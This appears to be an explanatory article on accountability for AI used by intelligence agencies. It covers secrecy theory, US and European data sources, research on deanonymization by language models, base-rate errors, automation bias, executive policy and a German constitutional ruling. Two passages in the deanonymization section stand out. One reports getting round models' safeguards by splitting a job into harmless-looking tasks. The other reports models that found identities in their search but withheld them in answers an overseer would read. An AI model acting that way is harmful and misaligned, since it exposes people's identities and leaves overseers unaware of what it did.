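# Democratic control of AI systems used for government intelligence

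## What an intelligence AI system is and what accountability requires

Intelligence and security agencies gather information about threats to a state and report it to the government, mostly in secret. An intelligence AI system is artificial intelligence that searches, links, summarises or ranks the data an agency holds, such as intercepted calls and emails, location records bought from a broker, or the government's own visa and tax files. Democracies have to settle whether anyone outside the agency can hold it to account for how it uses these systems, and who should decide what the systems are for.

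DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises states on governing their security services, sorts intelligence uses of AI by stage in *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization* (2024). In collection, AI automates aerial reconnaissance and helps to verify targets in images. In processing, it filters large volumes of material for patterns and anomalies that an officer might miss. In analysis, it has taken over jobs that people used to do, such as matching faces and transcribing recordings. DCAF adds that outsiders do not know how far the services have adopted these uses, because the services keep that secret.

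In an invented case, an analyst at a domestic security agency asks an AI system, in ordinary English, which residents of a port city have been in contact with people tied to a certain foreign charity and have also travelled abroad in the past year. The system searches call records, purchased location data and border files, and returns forty names in order of concern, with a paragraph on each. The ninth is a nurse who phoned the charity eleven times about second-hand hospital beds. The agency has a record of the calls but not their content, so her paragraph mentions the calls and a trip abroad but not the beds. An official reads it and puts her on a watchlist. Border officers then take her aside whenever she flies, and nobody tells her why.

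An older database would have returned the records matching a name the analyst already had. In the nurse's case, the software also chose the name and wrote the account of her that the official relied on.

### The decisions to be controlled

At least six decisions lie behind those airport stops, and different people take them at different times.

1. Acquiring the system. Someone chose to buy or build it and someone approved the money, perhaps years before the analyst sat down.
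2. Feeding it data. Someone connected the call records to the border files, though the government may have collected each for a different reason.
3. Setting its purposes. A rule tells staff whether they may use the system only against terrorism, or also for immigration, ordinary crime and protest.
4. Running a search. One analyst can do this alone in under a minute.
5. Acting against a person. The official could have asked for the evidence behind the paragraph, or left the nurse off the watchlist.
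6. Switching it off. Somebody needs the authority to stop the system, in one office or everywhere, if it proves unreliable or if a government turns it on its opponents.

A control on one of these can leave the others unchecked. A court that approves the collection of call records may have no say in how analysts later search them. A legislature can approve funding without learning the purposes, and an appeal against a watchlist entry might not cover the search that produced it. The purposes are the easiest of the six to change unnoticed, because changing them requires no new purchases or data. As soon as someone widens the rule, the system that found the nurse can be used to find the organisers of a strike.

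### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be an official or a whole agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a court, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a minister, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians use the word more loosely, for almost anything good in government, and Bovens complained that it had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions". His narrower meaning can be checked against facts.

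Bovens says the actor "may" face consequences, so they must be possible, but nobody has to impose them in a given case. Without that possibility, the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences need not be legal penalties. A minister may have to resign, or an official may have to defend a blunder in front of cameras. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts as a forum if a parliament will act on them.

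This definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. It excludes transparency because an agency can publish its AI principles without addressing anyone who can make it answer questions. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and rules that steer conduct beforehand without requiring the actor to explain itself. For example, a software lock that blocks certain searches may work very well, but it gives no one an explanation. Prior approval by a judge is a borderline case. Bovens treats accountability as essentially retrospective, but he grants that an actor can also have to justify a plan before carrying it out, and may have to change it if the justification fails.

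A public body usually answers to several forums at once. Bovens lists political forums (elected representatives and, through them, voters), courts, administrative watchdogs such as inspectors and auditors, professional peers, and interest groups. They apply different standards, so a judge can accept a search that appals a legislator. Political accountability follows a chain of delegation in reverse. Voters delegate to representatives, who in parliamentary systems delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and each answers to whoever delegated to them. In intelligence, accountability is often weakest between representatives and voters, because a representative who has learned what the agency does may have no right to tell the voters.

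The forum also has to find the right actor. This is difficult because so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways a forum can respond: hold the organisation liable as a body, call the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He finds the last the fairest morally. It is also the hardest to apply to the nurse's case, where an engineer joined two datasets, a supplier tuned the ranking, an analyst worded the question loosely and an official trusted a paragraph, and each can blame another. Calling the agency's director is simpler, and the director at least cannot tell the committee that the matter belonged to another department.

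### How secrecy breaks each step

Secrecy can cut the relation at every point, and the nurse's search shows where.

The agency must first inform someone. Suppose it tells a legislative committee how many searches its staff ran last year, but not that one search can now scan the records of a whole city and pick out forty people. The number is accurate, but the committee can't learn from it how many people's records were searched. The nurse doesn't complain about the search because she has never heard of it.

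If the committee does hear of it, its members may be unable to show the material to an outside expert, so they depend on the agency to explain what "ninth in order of concern" means. The agency may not know either. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, calls this combination a double black box, because the AI is opaque and the agency using it works in secret. DCAF found that overseers get less support than the services do in keeping up with digital technology, and that trade secrecy also keeps AI out of public scrutiny.

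Citizens are less able to judge officials when those officials supply the evidence. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), the political theorist Rahul Sagar gives the example of US Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, who defended a warrantless surveillance programme as extremely helpful against terrorism, then said he could give no public examples because the programme was classified. Citizens could not test his claim. Sagar argues that disbelieving every such claim on principle does not solve the problem, since the public allowed officials to keep secrets on the understanding that some information does need protecting.

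The remaining requirement is that the actor can face consequences. A committee member who concludes that the agency wronged the nurse may be barred from saying so in public. This removes the threat ministers fear most, because voters cannot punish them for something they have not heard about. A supervisor inside the agency can still discipline the analyst. That is a form of accountability, but the forum then belongs to the same organisation as the actor and shares its interest in keeping quiet.

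### Legality and legitimacy

Whether the nurse's search was lawful is a separate question from whether the agency accounted for it. The search could comply with every statute even if nobody outside the agency ever asked about it. An agency could also account fully for an unlawful search, if it reported the search to a court, answered the judge's questions and lost the power to run others like it.

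Legitimacy is a separate issue, which law professor Mark Chinen treats in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009) as the question of whether citizens have a moral obligation to obey or respect what their government decides. Secrecy threatens legitimacy by undermining consent, because people have not really agreed to something if the other side withheld the relevant facts. Chinen's example is the period before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had ties to the terrorists who had attacked the United States, and both claims proved false.

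The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) that a secret policy can be legitimate. Democratic laws get their authority from who made them and how, so they bind even citizens who think a particular law mistaken. A policy's authority therefore does not depend on citizens approving its content. If they need not approve the content, she reasons, they need not know it either, and they can authorise a government to act within limits they have set without seeing each thing it does. The policy must stay within those limits, and there must be some working means of checking that it does. On this account, accountability is necessary but not sufficient for legitimate secret power.

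Mokrosinska's argument depends heavily on checking, and she suggests two substitutes for general publicity. A state can open its files after some years, which lets citizens find wrongdoing, but usually too late to repair it. Or it can show them now to a small committee. The committee depends on the agency's willingness to hand over the right papers, and its members may go easy on their own party's government. She thinks including opposition members and having more than one layer of review can reduce these problems. She concedes that a full answer needs a separate study, but if such committees mostly fail, her second condition is not met.

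### Thompson's problem of democratic secrecy

The best-known account of the underlying difficulty is *Democratic Secrecy*, a 1999 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Some policies work only if the public does not know about them, and citizens cannot judge a policy they do not know about. As Thompson puts it in a line quoted by Chinen, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". If the agency had published which patterns of calls and travel move a person up its list, the people it most wanted to find would have changed their habits. Thompson saw this as a conflict within democracy, because citizens want officials to answer to them but may also want, and vote for, protection that requires secrets.

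His solution is to let officials keep a secret if the decision to keep it is itself open to public argument, which he called "second order publicity about first order secrecy". He and Amy Gutmann had already proposed a test, which Sagar reproduces. Officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but the policy itself must be public, and so must the fact that its details are secret. Citizens must have the chance to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and to review the details after officials have carried it out.

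The test divides the material about an intelligence AI system fairly cleanly. The public would know that the agency runs AI over call records and purchased location data, for what purposes, who approves it, and how long the agency keeps the results, but not the names on the list or the signals behind the ranking. A system whose existence the agency conceals fails the test. Gutmann and Thompson call that a deep secret; when a secret is shallow, people know that something is being kept from them. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) gives a fuller account based on a similar idea, that government secrets differ in how many people know they exist. Mokrosinska defends only shallow secrecy, because a ban on access cannot guide anyone's actions if nobody has heard of it.

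Sagar doubts that the test can bind an unwilling government. Explaining why something is secret can give the secret away, and it is the executive that estimates this danger. It can therefore decline to give reasons, or give reasons too general to be informative. Sagar cites the US intelligence budget, whose total the government refused to disclose for most of half a century on the ground that even one figure would lead to questions about sources and methods.

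He is right about who decides by default, but the budget also shows that the default can change. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring publication of the total, and that October the government gave a figure of $43.5 billion. Once Congress had made second-order publicity a legal duty, it no longer depended on the executive's goodwill. But Congress had to know there was something to ask for, and with a new AI system it may have less information to go on than it does with a budget.

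Governments that resist disclosure usually argue that secrecy is necessary. Mokrosinska examined that argument in a later essay, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Defenders of secrecy commonly say that accountability must yield once a threat passes some threshold of seriousness. She argues that each unforeseen threat then becomes a reason to lower the threshold, until it restrains nothing. She cites the British government's repeated vetoes of requests for cabinet minutes. The law reserved the veto for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner observed that requests for cabinet minutes seemed by definition to be exceptional. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity alone cannot authorise secrecy, though a community may look back on a secret act and find no reason to regret it. A community can look back on a search this way only if a record of it survives.

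### Why American oversight exists

The United States built its present system of intelligence oversight after learning what its agencies had done without oversight. From 1956 to 1971 the Federal Bureau of Investigation ran COINTELPRO, a programme to disrupt and discredit domestic political groups. Its targets included communists, civil rights leaders, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents planted informers and sent false letters, and in 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as an invitation to kill himself.

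No official forum discovered this. Burglars took files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and mailed copies to newspapers, and in December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had also spied on Americans. Sagar calls leaking "circumvention" and argues that democracies in practice depend on it to expose the abuse of secrecy. This conclusion is uncomfortable because it makes oversight depend on the courage of private individuals.

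The Senate responded in January 1975 by creating a select committee under Frank Church of Idaho, with the power to demand documents and testimony. Its final report came out in April 1976. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over two decades and used them to build a computerised index of nearly one and a half million names.

Congress then created forums where there had been none. Each chamber set up a permanent intelligence committee. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 established the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISC, which sits mostly in secret. Before wiretapping someone inside the country for foreign intelligence, the government generally had to show a FISC judge probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The law was public and made after public argument,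 though the wiretaps it governed stayed secret. This is close to what Thompson later recommended.

Congress designed that procedure for an agency that already has a suspect and wants to listen to that person. In the nurse's case, the agency started with the records and had no suspect until the software flagged her.

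## What data goes in and what the AI can infer from it

Apart from warrants of that kind, American agencies have four main sources of data for an AI system to search. No judge decides whose records an agency takes from any of them.

### Where the data comes from

The best-known source is Section 702, a 2008 law under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, picks a foreign person or organisation and a "selector", such as a phone number or email address. American companies must hand over that target's communications. The FISC approves the procedures but has no part in choosing targets, according to *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, from the legal forum Just Security. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year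 before, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US agencies. The law lapsed in June 2026, but existing court approvals let collection continue until March 2027, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) notes.

Every Section 702 target must be a foreigner abroad. When Americans write to or phone a target, their messages and calls enter the database too. Agencies call this incidental collection, and the NSA has refused to say how many of Americans' messages it holds. If the charity the nurse phoned had been a target and she had emailed it about the beds, the agency would have had her emails, and an analyst who read them would probably have taken her off the list. More intrusive collection can clear people as well as incriminate them, but only if someone reads the material.

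Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence collection that the surveillance statutes don't cover. It rests on the president's authority, and the executive branch both writes the rules and supervises compliance. The order permits bulk collection abroad, in which an agency takes a whole flow of data without naming a target. Under a programme codenamed SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days. The CIA has run bulk programmes that took in Americans' financial records. According to Just Security, agencies almost certainly collect far more data under the order than under Section 702, but the government publishes no figures that would confirm this.

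Commercially available data is personal data, such as location records, that agencies buy from brokers instead of obtaining by warrant. Much of it comes from phone apps and online advertising. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists purchases that journalists and legislators have uncovered. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes the contents of messages. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, cites a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic to let its models analyse bulk commercial data on Americans.

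Agencies can buy this data mainly because no general law forbids it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that the warrant requirement applies when they compel a company to hand over data, not when the company sells it to them.

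Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) calls government purchases of personal data from brokers entirely legal. The Conversation's *US agencies buy vast quantities of personal information on the open market* (2023) calls them a legal grey area, because brokers mix public information with kinds that US law normally protects. "Grey area" seems closer to the truth, since the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2023 that several of its agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had broken federal law when they bought phone location data.

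The government's own files are the fourth source. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops one agency from passing a person's records to another without consent, with many exceptions. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", which directed agency heads to share and consolidate unclassified records across departments, with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud. That June the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's new cost-cutting office, see Social Security records while a lawsuit against their access continued. Merged records can later be used for other purposes. In The New Republic's *How ICE Keeps an Eye on Protestors*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says Homeland Security should have to account for the data it gets from other branches of government.

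### Data purchases in Europe

European agencies also buy data, often on an unclear legal basis. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, collects the known cases. Since 2022, at least three Hungarian services have used Webloc, which tracks phones through advertising data. Austria's interior ministry bought a related product and won't say whether it uses the location function. The Dutch services have acquired bulk datasets. Most contained tens of millions of entries, and most came from the internal systems of companies and institutions. In 2021, the French foreign intelligence service asked the legislature for explicit power to buy browsing data, but no such law has followed.

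Norway's oversight committee concluded that the intelligence service's purchases of metadata (records of who contacted whom and when, without the content) were unlawful under the current rules. The defence ministry replied that it now applies the same procedures to these purchases as to openly available information. Official overseers told the public about the data purchases in Norway and the Netherlands, while journalists and outside researchers revealed those in Hungary and many of those in the United States. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require federal law enforcement to disclose the data it buys.

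According to a British review quoted by Interface, intelligence services also use such data to build general tools. They train models on whole datasets without looking for any individual record. A rule that applies only when an analyst looks someone up would not cover this training.

### Linking records to one person

Before a system can describe someone, it has to work out which records belong to that person. Older software did this by matching identifiers such as names or phone numbers. ICE, for example, has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the data company Palantir, to join government and commercial records this way. Location data can identify people even without their names. One research team found that four points in time and place were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

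Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also link records through what people wrote. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave redacted interviews with scientists to widely available models with web search. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific published works, which revealed the authors and in some cases the interviewee. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

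*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, web links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the others. The process cost one to four dollars per person.

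To compare this approach with older methods, they also matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, in four steps:

1. A language model extracted facts about each person from their posts or profile.
2. The system turned these facts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for similar descriptions, and picked the 100 closest accounts.
3. One model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice.
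4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the system discarded matches below a threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. Embeddings alone found 4.4%. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues accept that the people in these tests may have been easier to find than someone who is hiding, because they had chosen to reveal who they were. They also say that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator but cost less. People who wrote more were easier to match. When the team linked Reddit users across film forums at 90% accuracy, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An agency that holds years of someone's messages has much more information than film reviews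 provide.

Removing names gives limited protection. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on 822 interviews generated from public facts about real people, so the correct identities were known. The best five configurations named the person in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Instructions to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, which an overseer who read only the answers would not have known.

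American intelligence reports use similar masking, usually replacing an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request. Just Security warns that a model could work out the name from a set of reports without anyone requesting it. The published tests used interviews and forum posts, so they make this plausible but don't show how often it would work on intelligence reports.

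### Searching, summarising and profiling

A keyword search finds the messages that contain a word. A language model can match on meaning, so a question about who is organising a protest may turn up someone who never used the word "protest". Matching on meaning makes it easier to find people who speak in code or slang, but a loosely worded question can also reach far more people than the analyst had in mind. Rules for searching Americans' data usually depend on the analyst typing a person's name, which this kind of search doesn't require.

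A language model can then combine thousands of documents into a summary, a job that older tools left to the analyst. Language models sometimes make things up, and they can answer the same question differently on different days. US intelligence rules require a finished report to list its sources so that a reader can check them. Just Security doubts that language models can meet this standard, because they generate text from patterns in their training data. This objection is weaker for systems that retrieve and cite the agency's own documents, though Just Security calls their effectiveness in intelligence work unproven. Citations also can't show what is missing. The paragraph about the nurse could have cited a genuine record for every sentence and still misled the official, because no record mentioned the beds.

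AI systems can infer things about a person that the person never stated. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' own labels about 85% of the time, though the users had not confirmed that those labels were correct. The model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time.

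Simpler software can do some of this. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) trained basic classifiers on Reddit comments and often predicted gender, country of origin or personality type better than a naive guess would, though the results varied widely between forums. Those classifiers needed labelled examples of each trait, whereas an analyst can ask a language model a new question in plain English, including who in a dataset has a given trait. Just Security gives the example of asking who holds "unAmerican" views. The model would probably produce a list, although the question has no correct answer.

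During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Lermen and colleagues built an AI agent that tries to identify people online, and at the prices they paid, running it on 100,000 people would cost at most $400,000. The comparison is rough, because the army's agents also infiltrated meetings, and identifying someone online takes less work than keeping a file on them. Still, a programme that once needed the cooperation of 1,500 people might now need only a few analysts and a modest budget.

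### Ranking people and the base-rate problem

In the last step, the system scores people and ranks them by level of concern. Even a very accurate system can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags at this step.

Suppose an agency scans the records of 300 million people, 3,000 of whom are plotting an attack. The system flags 99% of the plotters and only 0.1% of the innocent.

| | Plotters | Innocent people |
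|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,970 | 299,997 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 299,697,003 |

The agency now has a list of 302,967 people, and about 1% of them are plotters. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

share of flagged people who are plotters = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of plotters in the population (here 0.00001), s the share of plotters flagged (0.99) and f the share of innocent people flagged (0.001). Because p is so small, f decides the result. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than in the example.

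A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Applying it to the flagged list would leave about 2,940 plotters and 300 innocent people. But a second test of the same records tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. If the system flagged the nurse because of her eleven calls to the charity, another model using the same call records may well flag her again, whereas an investigator who phones the hospital gets information that isn't in those records.

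The agency could also raise the threshold and accept that it will miss more plotters. Lermen and colleagues studied this trade-off for re-identification. They estimated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a true match, their method could find at least 9% of the matches with 90% of its answers correct. To be that accurate, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the profiles that had no true match. The test included 5,000 such profiles, far too few to measure an error rate that small, and the researchers acknowledge that estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. To support a claim of similar accuracy in finding plotters, an agency would need to test its system on millions of innocent people.

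### Why these predictions are hard to check

The figures in the example depend on knowing who the plotters were, which an agency doesn't. If a system flags someone who never attacks anyone, either the system was wrong or something stopped the attack, perhaps the agency's own intervention. If an unflagged person does attack, the system may have missed a warning sign or there may have been none to find. Just Security concludes that predictions about human behaviour have no complete "ground truth", meaning a set of known correct answers to test against. Re-identification can be tested, because the LinkedIn profile shows whether the match is correct.

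Agencies can test a system on past cases, but there are few of these, and they include only plots that somebody discovered. A system trained on them will flag people who resemble those earlier investigators chose to pursue. If investigators watched one community more closely than others, the system will probably give its members higher scores, and those scores will look accurate when tested on past cases.

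A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for testing its accuracy. Wen and Li found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's identifications were right 44% of the time when it marked its confidence as "high", and 97% of the time when it marked it as "very high". When they switched off web search for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the accuracy of its "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%. They could measure this because they knew the right names, but nobody has correct answers against which to check a ranking such as "ninth in order of concern".

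### Automation bias

A human reviewer is supposed to catch these errors, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output more than the evidence warrants, can lead reviewers to act on a wrong flag without checking it or to stop looking for problems the system hasn't flagged. Fluent writing may make this worse, because a well-written paragraph about a nurse's foreign contacts reads like the work of a colleague who has looked into her, whereas a score of 0.7 looks like an estimate.

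Officials also have an incentive to leave a flag in place. An official who takes the nurse off the watchlist will be blamed if she turns out to be dangerous. If he leaves her on it, she misses some flights and he probably never hears about it. Training reviewers to be sceptical won't change these consequences. Just Security suggests that analysts may reasonably fear ignoring a correct flag more than acting on a false one. This is an inference from research on automation bias and from how agencies work, not a measurement of intelligence analysts, but it fits the official's position well.

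### The case for using AI

The agencies' first argument for using AI is that they collect more than people can review. No staff could listen to a month of a whole country's phone calls, so most of what an agency collects in bulk goes unheard, whether or not it is important. A language model can translate a message in a language that nobody on shift speaks, and it can sort thousands of intercepts so that analysts first read the ones most likely to matter, which is useful in an emergency when hours count. In Cybernews' *FBI wants Flock access, Claude's a snitch, and AI sets food prices*, FBI director Kash Patel makes a similar argument for commercial licence-plate data, saying that it has repeatedly helped to rescue kidnapped children. The same article cites a letter from members of Congress about a Texas police department that searched more than 80,000 plate readers for a woman it suspected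 of ending her own pregnancy.

Supporters can also argue that AI protects privacy. If software discards a family's irrelevant messages, no officer reads them, whereas an analyst working by hand might read hundreds before finding one that matters. This benefit is real when the software searches for something specific and the agency deletes the rest. It is weaker when the software ranks a whole population. In the example above, the software spares nearly 300 million people from human attention but sends an analyst 300,000 innocent people, most of whom nobody would otherwise have looked at. If the agency keeps the discarded messages, officers can still retrieve them in a later search.

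Translation is the easiest of these uses to defend, because a linguist can check it against the original. How defensible triage is depends on whom the system screens. Suppose an agency applies the same system only to 10,000 contacts of known plotters, 100 of whom are plotters themselves. It would flag 99 plotters and about 10 innocent people, few enough for investigators to check one by one. Section 702 collection can supply such a pool, because it starts from a chosen target. Purchased location data and merged government files, by contrast, cover people whom nobody had reason to suspect.

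## Rules and approval before the system is used

Suppose the agency that flagged the nurse built its system to find people who help terrorists, and a new minister wants to use it to find residents who have overstayed their visas. The call records, location data and border files are already connected, so an engineer could make the change in an afternoon. Anyone who wants to prevent the change, or at least be consulted first, has to rely on a limit set beforehand. That limit may be an executive policy, a statute that a court can strike down, or a requirement to get an outsider's approval.

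### American executive policy since 2024

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), banned some uses. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free speech. They also could not let AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, or circulate analysis based only on AI output without warning the reader. Because the first ban applied only to tracking based "solely" on the exercise of rights, an agency that tracked a protester because of the protest and one odd bank transfer would probably have complied.

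Other uses counted as high impact, which meant that agencies could go ahead after certain checks. One was labelling someone a suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty, their job or their ability to enter the country, so the framework would have covered the nurse's watchlisting. Before using such a system, an agency had to:

1. assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data, and drop it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks;
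2. test it in realistic conditions;
3. have someone not directly involved in building it evaluate it, where practicable;
4. check whether its accuracy differed between demographic groups;
5. train its operators, guard against automation bias and decide who would answer for the results.

The evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer. That officer could also waive any of the checks for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if a check would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not waive the bans. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days.

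The minister's visa search would have needed a new review, because the framework applied to each use of a system and presumed that AI that significantly influenced immigration decisions was high impact. But everyone who could have objected worked for the executive, so the actor and the forum, in Bovens's terms, belonged to the same government. Agencies sent their lists of high-impact uses to the national security adviser, and the framework gave nobody a right to sue.

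Agencies had until April 2025 to begin the checks, by which time Biden had left office. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, had pointed out before the handover that Donald Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. On 5 June 2026, more than 16 months into his term, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance".

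NSPM-11 is mostly about adopting AI faster, but it also forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since that was already illegal, and it doesn't cover the lawful kinds that the older framework restricted. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that agencies no longer have a list of banned or high-impact uses. The memorandum also refers to the privacy of American "citizens", which leaves out the other residents whom a visa search would look for. EPIC criticises this wording because the constitution protects those residents too.

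Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead reads NSPM-11 as part of a turn towards caution. Some of the memorandum's provisions support this reading. They hold agency heads responsible for civil liberties and order officials to write a governance policy within 90 days and testing methods within 120. The 90 days ended in early September 2026, but no such policy seems to have been published. Without one, NSPM-11 requires little more than that the visa search be lawful.

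Individual departments also write their own rules. A revised directive at the Department of Homeland Security took effect in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. The directive keeps a ban on improper large-scale monitoring but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that such a waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and never expires. The directive also tells staff to share AI models across the department and the wider government. Bowman expects one office to pick up a model that another office had reviewed for a different mission. The visa search could happen this way without any minister ordering it.

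Executive policy can also fail because senior officials don't know what agencies are doing. EPIC (2024) reminded a federal privacy board that ODNI had found no overarching rules for the agencies' purchases of commercial data and did not know how much they were buying. Still, executive policy can be more detailed than legislation. Officials can write rules about automation bias or test conditions within months and revise them when the technology changes, which few legislatures manage.

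### AI laws that exclude national security

General laws on AI rarely fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. The usual justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, also from 2024, lets states exclude activities that protect national security interests, though those activities must still comply with human rights law. In the United States, the White House budget office writes the AI rules for civilian agencies, which generally do not apply to national security systems. Lawfare described Biden's memorandum as the defence and intelligence counterpart to these rules, so rescinding it left a gap that they did not fill.

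The European exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act can apply to an agency's system that also serves ordinary policing or migration control. The visa search would probably bring the minister's system under the Act, unless the government managed to present overstaying a visa as a threat to national security.

### Germany's 2023 judgment

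German limits on data analysis come from the constitution, so a new government cannot simply rescind them. Hesse passed a law in 2018 that let its police link separate databases and search across them to prevent serious crime. They did so thousands of times a year on hessenDATA, a platform that runs on Palantir software. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but had not yet used it. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) found both laws unconstitutional. The court explains its reasons in an English summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023).

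The court first considered whose rights are at stake. German law recognises a right to informational self-determination, which is roughly a person's right to decide how others use their data. Automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data it processes, including people it never flags. In the earlier example, that would be everyone whose data appears in the 300 million records.

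How serious the interference is depends partly on how the police obtained the data. The law can generally allow the same authority to reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the court applies a test called hypothetical recollection, under which the police must in effect be able to justify collecting the data again for that purpose. They need a specific lead, and the crime or danger must be about as serious as the kind that justified the original collection.

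It depends also on what the analysis can reveal. The interference grows with the amount of data and the breadth of the methods, with the rate of error and the risk of discrimination, and with the difficulty of retracing how the software made a connection. A large language model searching merged records would do badly on most of these counts. The more intrusive the analysis a law permits, the stricter the conditions for using it must be:

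| What the law lets the police do | When they may do it |
|---|---|
| Analyse wide-ranging data with few limits on method, enough to build profiles | When there is an identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty |
| Use narrower data or methods that intrude less | When there is an identifiable danger of at least considerable crimes, or on a weaker basis if the interests at stake are especially weighty |
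| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | When the use respects the limits on purpose |

An identifiable danger need not be imminent, but facts in the particular case must point to it. The Hesse and Hamburg laws set almost no limits on data or methods, so they had to meet the strictest condition, and they fell far short of it. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, including self-learning systems and searches for mere statistical anomalies, even though software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. This matters for AI because a model update can expand what the police are able to do without any change to the wording of the law.

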